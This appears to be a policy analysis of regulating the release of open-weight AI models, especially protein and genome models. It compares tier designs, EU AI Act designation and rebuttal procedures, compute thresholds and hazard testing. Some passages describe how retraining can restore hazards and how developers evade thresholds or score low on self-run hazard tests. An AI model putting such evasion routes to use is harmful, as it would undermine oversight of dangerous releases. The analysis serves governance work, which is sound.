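Suppose a university publishes a small protein model that no test finds hazardous, and another group later trains it on measurements from dangerous viruses. Suppose a second university wants to publish a harmless model that predicts whether drugs will bind to proteins. A good rule would restrict the retrained model but not the drug model.

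| Design | Model retrained to be more hazardous | Harmless model in a feared field |
|---|---|---|
| Carve-out for science | Missed, because it still does only science | Free |
| Domain trigger | Reviewed only if it exceeds the size limit | Reviewed only if it exceeds the size limit |
| Hazard test for every model | Caught if its new developer submits it | Free after a test |
| Toh and Jain's tiers | Moves up if its new developer submits it | Probably the middle tier |
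| Managed access | Unrestricted if the original was at level 1 | Free at level 1 |
| Manhattan Institute's trade | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the designs reliably catches the retrained model, because the second group can retrain it without telling anyone. Testing every modified version isn't realistic, since Hugging Face hosts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to the Manhattan Institute.

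Toh and Jain oppose publishing frontier weights mainly because evaluating the original model provides little information about modified versions. They would provisionally raise a model's tier if its safeguards could be removed. This rule works for a chatbot but not for a protein model, which has no refusals to remove. For a protein model, an assessor would have to estimate the effect of further training before release.

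Managed access deals with this case best when the model is already at level 2 or above and stays on a server. Some APIs let users train a model further without receiving its weights, so the host could check the new data and stop the training. The original model in this example would be at level 1, where there is no host to do this.

A generality limit works better when retraining makes a model broader rather than more hazardous. For example, someone might connect a genome model to a language model so that it could answer questions in words, and the combination would no longer qualify for a carve-out for purely scientific tools. But the limit would still depend on that person reporting the change, and the European Commission's guidelines rarely impose duties on people who modify a model.

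The harmless model is easier to protect from restriction, and the carve-out does so with the least effort. A domain trigger with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would also exempt most harmless biological models, but only because they are small, so it would exempt small dangerous ones too.

Toh and Jain's tiers are harder on it. A system offered for research belongs at least in the middle tier, whatever its hazard, though its weights might still be open under a licence with restrictions on use. If its developer offered it for practical work in biological design, it would go to the top tier, and nobody could publish it. Taking the highest of four scores also makes overrating more likely. If each score had an independent 10% chance of being too high, the chance that at least one was too high would be:

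1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

The same method makes it less likely that a dangerous model is released, so it is better suited to models whose release would be disastrous than to ordinary laboratory software.

Carter and Butchello's approach handles harmless models best, because it grades what a tool does instead of its field. Their example of level 1 is a model that predicts whether molecules will attach to a protein. But a developer first has to work out which level a model belongs to, and the developers they interviewed mostly judged biosecurity risk case by case, with little guidance. A regulator could make this easier by using a model's field only to decide who fills in a short form about the tool's purpose, training data and laboratory results. Most developers would fill it in once and publish as planned, and experts could spend their time on the few models whose forms raised concern.

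## Who places a model in a tier, and how can the decision be challenged?

A short form about a protein or genome model is only as reliable as its answers, and the person best placed to give them usually wants to publish the model. Laws and proposals address this problem with four procedures, often in combination.

| Procedure | Example | Who decides, and from what | How a developer can challenge the result |
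|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | Most US export controls | The developer, from a published list | Ask the authority for an official ruling |
| Presumption | EU systemic-risk tier, above the compute threshold | The law, from a number the developer reports | Show that the model doesn't belong there |
| Designation | EU systemic-risk tier, for models the threshold misses | An authority, case by case | Ask for a reassessment, or sue |
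| Certification | Aguirre's safe harbours for narrow and passive AI | An agency or accredited auditor, from the developer's evidence | Depends on the scheme |

If nobody has tested a model, the decision depends on who had to produce the evidence. There is usually very little evidence about narrow biological models.

### The EU procedure

A general-purpose model enters the AI Act's systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models (Article 51(1)(a)). It also enters if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (Article 51(1)(b)). Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official web copy of the text as amended in July 2026, contains the rest of the procedure:

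1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will (Article 52(1)).
2. With the notice, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk (Article 52(2)).
3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the tier (Article 52(3)).
4. The Commission may also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII (Article 52(4)).
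5. The developer of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal (Article 52(5)).
6. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the tier, subject to trade secrets (Article 52(6)).

Developers can give notice before the model exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* records that the drafters expected companies to know early whether a model would pass the threshold, because they reserve computing power well in advance. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run and to report the estimate along with their method. This early report is probably the most useful step for an open-weight model, because it can give officials months to act before anyone downloads the weights.

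A developer must supply evidence to rebut the presumption, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and gives weight to how far the model exceeds the threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, it must send a draft decision, hear the developer and give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, but the developer's duties apply in the meantime, so the developer doesn't benefit from delay.

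The European Commission does not accept safeguards, such as a promise that the model will refuse dangerous requests, as a reason to leave the tier. The guidelines don't settle whether excluding training data counts as a safeguard. The Commission invites information on how a developer selected its data, so a developer could argue that leaving out virus data limits what its model can do, but the Commission might disagree.

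The rebuttal is poorly suited to decisions about open release because it mostly concerns how a model's capabilities compare with those of the best models. The European Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve. A company that trained an open-weight model with 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore be freed from the duty to test for systemic risk by showing that the model is well behind the leading closed models, even if it was hazardous.

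The Commission may soon face many such arguments. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. Article 51(3) lets the Commission update the threshold.

### Designation and its limits

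Designation exists for models that the compute threshold misses. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the model's inputs and outputs, its results in capability tests, its autonomy and tools, and its number of users. The criterion on inputs and outputs gives biological sequences as an example, so the drafters evidently had models of DNA or proteins in mind.

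But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose AI model, and a model that handles only DNA probably isn't one. The mention of biological sequences therefore matters mainly for a language model that also reads and writes DNA. The developer of a designated model can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, as with other Commission decisions. If the model handled only DNA, its developer would have a strong argument that the Commission had exceeded its powers.

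Designation can also come too late, because a developer doesn't have to notify the Commission about a model below the threshold. The developer's extra duties start only when the Commission tells it of the designation, and by then thousands of people might have copied the model.

The 60-member scientific panel could give earlier warning, since its members may hear about a worrying project from colleagues. It had only recently held its first meeting when the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* appeared in late July 2026. Work on the designation criteria has also been delayed. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that listed the criteria among the tasks to postpone that year. The Commission can still use Annex XIII as it stands.

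As of early December 2026, no designation under Article 52(4) and no successful rebuttal appeared to be public. Either could have happened privately, since the European Commission calls confidential talks with developers its "first tool of choice", and a model that left the tier after a successful rebuttal would not be on the list that Article 52(6) requires. The AI Office seems to have a working view of which developers have models in the tier. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office's first formal requests, sent in late August, included extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

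The Commission has been more open under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. On 31 August it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, after OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users for its search function, above the 45 million threshold. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, Roblox qualified the same day with 46.6 million, also a self-reported figure. Designation is easier when it is based on a number that companies already count, and no such number exists for misuse hazard.

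### Self-classification and audits in the United States

A US exporter that is unsure how to classify its product can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an official ruling. Asking is usually optional, but a company that misclassifies a product can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. For some encryption products the request is mandatory, and the company can generally start exporting 30 days after filing unless officials object.

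A filing followed by a short wait would suit open release better than an optional ruling, because officials could review a model before publication, and a harmless model would not be held up indefinitely if they never replied. A genome model's hazard is harder to measure than a laser beam, and the exemption for published material currently lets the developer post the weights without classifying the model first. The June 2026 letters to Anthropic were closer to designation, but there were no published criteria behind them and no procedure like the one in Article 52(5).

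The recent state laws also start with self-classification. Under California's SB 53, the developer adds up its own compute and revenue. The law has no procedure for showing that a model above the threshold is harmless or for adding a dangerous model below it. It does not require an independent audit. A large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by disclosing that none did.

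Audits more often check a company that is already in a tier than place it in one. The Digital Services Act requires annual audits by accredited outsiders, and the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors. An auditor who certified the tier would have more influence over release, and would need to be independent of a client that wants a low rating. The terms of a review also matter a lot, and the client may set them, as OpenAI did with the scope of METR's review of gpt-oss.

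There may not be enough independent evaluators. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". The European Commission also expects evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first. Few evaluators work on protein or genome models.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. An auditor who accepts those choices can certify only that the developer followed its own rules. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let outsiders compare two developers without forcing both to make the same choices.

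### When someone else modifies an open model

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the weights. The model is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the company does not have to give notice. Other people then start to modify the model.

The European Commission's one-third test stands in for a broader one, which asks whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For this model, a modifier becomes a provider above:

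3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 10²⁴ FLOP

When a developer builds on existing weights, the compute behind those weights also counts towards the systemic-risk threshold. The results for four invented modifications are:

| Modification | New compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Is the modifier a provider? | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a small specialist dataset | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | About 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
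| Heavy adaptation to one industry | 9 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Half as much training again | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| A much longer training run | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

The figure in the first row assumes that the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and that the modifier trains it on 300 million tokens, about the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore filtered knowledge:

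6 × 100,000,000,000 × 300,000,000 = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 1/5,600 of the compute that would make the modifier a provider. This row matters most for misuse because a small set of dangerous data could change a model's hazard far more than a long training run on ordinary text. The European Commission's underlying test might cover such a change, since it refers to systemic risk, but the change could fall far below the Commission's compute figure. The Commission accepts that few current modifications meet the compute criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

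In the third row, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. For example, it would document the extra training and summarise the extra data. The original company would remain responsible for the rest. If the original company did the extra training itself, the Commission would treat the result as the same model, and the company would have to notify the Commission once total training compute was set to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

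The threshold also depends on what the modifier knows. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, and the model is not in the systemic-risk tier, the European Commission substitutes a third of 10²³ FLOP:

10²³ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP

This is one-thirtieth of the figure for a modifier who knows the compute, so the industry adaptation in the second row would now make its author a provider. An open-weight developer can spare its users this uncertainty by publishing its compute.

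A hazard-based rule would need to divide responsibility differently. Before the weights are public, only the first publisher can test what cheap modifications would do, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss, so it makes sense to hold the publisher responsible for cheap and foreseeable changes. Someone who later trains the model on measurements from dangerous viruses has made a new choice and should have to submit the result before publishing it. That person may be anonymous or in another country, which is one more reason to test before the first release.

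### Who gains from which mistake

A developer usually gains from a lower tier, which means less testing and an earlier release. Even an honest developer has some leeway, since with the permitted 30% error a model reported at 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 10²⁵. Frankness can also hurt a developer. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That view is reasonable, but it gives companies a reason not to look too closely for dangers in their own systems. Virkkunen also suspected that some of the warnings were marketing, so a few companies may gain by exaggerating.

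An authority has the opposite incentive. If it lets through a model that later helps someone cause a disaster, it will be blamed, but few people will notice a vaccine project that stalled because a model stayed private. This suggests that an authority would place too many models in the top tier. So far, though, the Commission has made no publicly known designations. This may be due more to a lack of staff and information than to a lack of caution. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay in getting access at three months. An authority short of staff and information could miss dangers for years and then overreact after an accident.

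Since only a wrong decision to withhold can be reversed, waiting is often worth its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding a harmless model for six months costs society 1 unit and publishing a dangerous one costs 300. If the regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous:

Expected cost of publishing now: 0.01 × 300 = 3

Expected cost of waiting: 0.99 × 1 ≈ 1

Waiting is better in this case. If the chance were 0.2%, the expected loss would be 0.6 from publishing and still about 1 from waiting, so the regulator should allow the release. The asymmetry justifies caution when there is a specific reason for concern about a model, but not for every biology model.

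The argument for waiting is weaker if a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, since waiting then prevents only a few months of misuse. A decision to withhold can also be hard to reverse, because a university group may lose its funding or students while it waits, and nobody may ever request a reassessment. A right to reassessment helps only developers who are still around to use it, so the authority should have to reopen its own decisions on a fixed date.

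### The burden of proof

Under a generality-based criterion, the developer should bear the burden of proof once its model passes the threshold. It knows how much compute it used, has the test results, and can show with little effort that a model is weak or narrow if that is the case. The EU rule is fair in placing the burden there, though a rebuttal should also have to address hazard before the weights are released.

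Under a hazard-based criterion, the same rule would be too harsh for most narrow models. Tests rarely prove safety, so a small university laboratory would probably give up if asked for proof. Putting the whole burden of proof on the authority would be too lenient, because officials can't gather evidence about a model they have never heard of.

The burden of proof could shift in stages. The authority would first publish a short list of worrying functions, such as designing viruses that infect people, and justify each one. A developer whose model performed a listed function would have to file its test results and wait. The authority would then have a fixed period to show a specific reason for concern. If it did, the developer would have to answer that concern before publishing the model.

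The hardest choice is what happens if the authority hasn't decided by the end of the period. If release is then allowed by default, an understaffed office will let dangerous models through. Blocking release by default will hold back harmless models, and a US court might consider it an unlawful prior restraint, since *Freedman* put the burden of proof on the censor. The authority could reasonably allow release by default for most listed functions. For the few that could contribute to a pandemic, it could hold the model back a little longer while a judge decides.

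## Which criterion can a regulator apply in practice?

A procedure that starts from a list of worrying functions works only if officials can find the models that perform those functions and test them before the deadline. Officials could apply a practical criterion before training ends, check it with few resources and publish it in full. Developers would find it hard to evade, and legislators would rarely have to update it.

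In practice, a generality-based criterion is nearly always a training compute threshold. A hazard-based criterion can be a published list of functions, such as designing viruses that infect people, or a test of what the finished model can do. Lists and tests do very differently on the five points.

| | Compute threshold | List of functions | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training ends? | Yes | Usually | No |
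| Cheap to check? | Yes, with the developer's records | Yes, once officials know the model exists | No |
| Hard to evade? | Less so each year | Partly | Only if an outsider runs it |
| Slow to age? | No | Yes | No |
| Publishable? | Yes | Yes | Only in part |

### Timing and cost

A company can estimate its training compute months ahead because it has to reserve the chips. It can't test a model before building it, but a team that sets out to design viral proteins knows this from the start and picks its training data accordingly. Some criteria can't be checked this early. According to JT&N, the entry on AI agents in China's draft export catalogue refers to how deep a task the agent can carry out, its accuracy and its success rate, which a developer can measure only on a working agent.

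Knowing early whether a model meets the criterion matters less for a release rule than for a limit on training. MIRI's draft treaty has to prevent a training run from starting, whereas a regulator applying a release rule only has to decide before the weights go online. Early notice is also of little use for a biological model that takes a day to train.

Compute is easy to check because the developer already has the figures. Breadth is harder to check because the European Commission offers no method for counting distinct tasks, and people who catalogue models don't always agree with regulators about what is general. Manlangit and colleagues found that Epoch AI had filed the protein models ESM-2 and ESM-3 under "general purpose", though neither would meet the Commission's criterion, which requires language or images. The generality-based criterion is therefore easy to apply only because regulators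 use compute as a substitute for breadth.

Officials can easily apply a list of functions to a model they know about, but finding the models is difficult. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a paper from the British research centre GovAI, contrasts the handful of companies that build leading language models with the many research groups, in several countries, that build biological tools. The paper expresses doubt that self-regulation would work for so many developers, or that compute thresholds would identify the riskiest tools.

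Manlangit and colleagues tried to count protein-engineering models by country, but they assigned only 103 of the 361 models in their database to a country. Their specialised database included three successors of RFdiffusion, an influential protein design tool, while Epoch AI's general database listed only the original. The general database also omitted ProteinMPNN, another influential tool. These counts come from a hackathon paper and are rough, but a regulator relying on a general registry would have the same gaps. A registry compiled from published papers has a more serious flaw for decisions about release, because it lists a model only after it has been released.

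### Who would run the tests

Hazard tests take far more work than either alternative. Establishing a human baseline for ABC-Bench alone took 175 hours of experts' time, and the trial with beginners took eight weeks in a laboratory.

The public bodies that might run such tests have limited capacity. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but few staff to oversee systemic-risk models. No British law requires developers to submit their models to AISI. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

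The AI Office has powers only over general-purpose models, and the results AISI and CAISI have published also concern general models. A regulator that wanted to test protein and genome models would need money, and it would also have to build much of the expertise from scratch.

Testing also takes time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, calls evidence the main constraint on reducing risk. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and used models from 2022. Cyber testing has since become faster, and AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 within months of its release. But that assessment used automated exercises on computers, and the Federation's experts thought biology was harder to measure because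 data are uneven, results vary with conditions and much of the skill is tacit.

They also wanted evaluators to test whole systems, since users chain tools together and move between models. That is good advice, but each narrow model would then need testing with several agents. A regulator with CAISI's budget can't do this for every release, so it needs a cheap way to choose which models to test.

### Evasion and ageing

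Developers can get below a compute threshold by distilling a larger model or training more efficiently, and they can avoid a parameter threshold even more easily. China's draft would create another loophole by excluding lightweight versions of a model that run on a customer's own device. A compressed model on a foreign customer's phone still puts its weights abroad. JT&N notes that the ministry has not defined the exclusion in detail. The firm advises companies not to rely on the label "on-device model" alone.

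Developers can evade a list of functions by changing how they describe a model. A team could present a virus model as a general protein model, much as a developer could have escaped the US entry on satellite-image software by removing the software's graphical interface. Officials can make this harder by asking what data the team used, since the team would struggle to explain why a model unrelated to viruses that infect people was trained on data about them. A hazard test is harder to evade by redescribing the model, but a developer that runs its own test can get a low score by making little effort to improve the model first.

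Size thresholds become outdated fastest. China's proposed threshold of two trillion parameters would cover four Chinese models today. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.AI all have models near or above one trillion parameters, and expects their next releases to exceed two trillion. The threshold might soon cover the main releases of most leading Chinese developers.

China's top-ten test avoids this problem because its threshold rises as models improve, but a model's rank can change when its abilities have not. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (August 2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a ranking of models, behind two versions of Claude. K3 will fall in the ranking as better models appear, but everyone who downloaded it will still have the same weights. Ranking bodies also frequently disagree, as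 ChinaTalk notes, and nobody can know a model's rank before the model exists.

A function such as designing viruses that infect people will be as worrying in ten years as it is now. Test scores will be outdated much sooner, since three of the eight models tested on ABC-Bench already had perfect scores on one task. A low hazard rating also becomes less reliable as better agents become able to run the same tool.

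### How much of a hazard tier can be public

A regulator can publish a compute threshold without helping anyone misuse a model, but someone looking for a dangerous tool could use a published ranking of hazardous models to find the most hazardous ones.

The Global Risk Index put 13 biological tools in its highest tier but does not name them. Eight were fully open source, so a list of names would have directed people to dangerous tools that anyone could download. Manlangit and colleagues likewise withheld the data files that connected particular tools to risks. RAND plans to share the detailed assessments in its new Observatory only with trusted governments.

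Hazard tiers may therefore have to stay partly secret. Universities then couldn't check whether they were treated the same as their competitors, and a court would find it hard to review a decision made on secret grounds. OpenAI's private threshold for biology caused a similar problem for METR on a smaller scale.

The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable suggested making general findings public for accountability and sharing sensitive details with selected people. For release decisions, a regulator could publish the list of functions, the procedure, the deadlines and the number of models in each tier, and confidentially give each developer its own rating with reasons. China's draft suggests that published hazard entries can be fairly exact, at least outside biology, since IT之家 quotes the commerce ministry as saying that most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators.

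Keeping the names of hazardous models secret matters more when the models are already public. If a regulator names a model that its developer has agreed to withhold, the main risk is theft, which the developer can guard against. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, and naming it would show anyone which model to use for harm. Even so, publishing the reason for withholding a new model could lead people to an older public model with the same function.

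### Six models under five rules

The table assumes that the model falls within each rule's territorial scope. Under the EU criterion, a general-purpose model is one trained with 10²³ FLOP of compute that can output language or images, and the systemic-risk tier starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. The state laws are those of California and New York. The China column uses the draft's size and ranking tests.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU general-purpose criterion | EU systemic tier | State laws (10²⁶) | Revoked US biological threshold (10²³) | China's draft |
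|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (frontier closed language model) | Unknown | Yes | Very probably | Probably | No | Yes, by rank |
| Kimi K3 | Unknown | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No | Yes, by parameters, but exempt because already public |
| Language model with one billion parameters | Unknown without its token count | Only if trained on more than about 17 trillion tokens | No | No | No | Not by size |
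| GraphCast (weather) | Unknown, but does not change the result | No | No | No | No | Not by size |
| AlphaFold (protein structures) | Uncertain, but well below 10²³ | No | No | No | No | Not by size |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No | Yes | Not by size |

The K3 entries are estimates. The rule of thumb for training compute, applied to the 104 billion parameters that K3 uses per token, shows how much text would take it past each threshold:

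10²³ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 160 billion tokens

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

Moonshot would certainly have used more than 160 billion tokens, since O'Brien and colleagues trained their much smaller experimental models on 550 billion. One of the European Commission's reference models was trained on 36 trillion. Training K3 on that much text would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to ChinaTalk's figure for the largest Chinese training runs. That would put K3 in the EU's systemic tier and well below the American thresholds. The estimate excludes any later training, so the total could be higher.

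Only the revoked US threshold would have covered Evo 2, and only because of the model's size and the type of data it was trained on. The threshold would have imposed the same reporting duty on a model of that size trained only on crop genomes, but none on a small model built to redesign human viruses.

China's ranking test might cover the narrow models by accident. Its measures include specialised ability, and according to ChinaTalk, a top-ten place on one narrow measure could be enough to qualify. If the ministry counted AlphaFold or Evo 2 as a "large model", either might qualify by being among the best in its own field. Such a ranking would be a poor proxy for hazard, since the best weather model would qualify in the same way.

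### A screening example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose developers want to publish 1,000 models in a year, and 20 of them are hazardous. Twelve of the 20 are among 50 large general models, and the other eight are among 60 models that design biological or chemical molecules. The remaining 890 are harmless. A test catches 90% of the hazardous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

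If the regulator tests both groups, it runs 110 tests, and the average result is:

Hazardous models caught: 0.90 × 20 = 18

Harmless models wrongly flagged: 0.05 × (110 − 20) = 4.5

The last column below assumes, as before, that one expert spends two weeks on each model and works 46 weeks a year.

| Models tested | Tests | Hazardous models caught | Hazardous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Expert-years |
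|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general models only | 50 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| All models | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 43 |
| Both groups | 110 | 18 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Testing only the large models is cheap but misses nearly half of the hazardous ones, including all eight design models. Testing every model catches as many hazardous ones as testing both groups, but it costs nine times as much and delays 49 harmless releases instead of about five. Most flags would then be mistakes, so developers and officials would probably take them less seriously.

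On these figures, a compute threshold is useful for identifying the 50 large models. A list of functions identifies the other 60, and the hazard test determines what happens to a model in either group. This result depends on several assumptions, some of which favour testing both groups.

The example assumes that the test works equally well on both groups, but assessors have much less experience with design models. If it caught only half of the hazardous design models, the total would fall from 18 to 14.8. The example also assumes that officials know about all 60 design models. If a registry as incomplete as those Manlangit and colleagues compared listed only half of them, the regulator would on average catch 3.6 of the eight hazardous ones instead of 7.2.

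The example also assumes that 13% of the design models are hazardous, which may be too high. The Global Risk Index put 23% of the advanced tools it scored in its top tier, but these were only about 1% of all the tools it found. If only one of the 60 design models were hazardous, the regulator would need about 67 tests of design models for each hazardous one it caught. That might still be worthwhile if the hazardous model could contribute to a pandemic.

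The most important assumption is that the two groups contain every hazardous model. Suppose instead that ten of the 20 are large general models, five are design models and five are among the other 890, perhaps as small hacking tools or models that predict how a virus will mutate but don't design anything. Testing both groups would then catch 13.5, and testing everything would still catch 18. Catching the extra 4.5 would take 890 more tests, or nearly 200 per hazardous model, compared with about eight in the two groups.

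If a regulator checked the assumption by testing a random sample of 50 of the other models, the sample would include at least one of the five only about 25% of the time. Finding nothing would therefore be weak evidence that the list of functions was complete.
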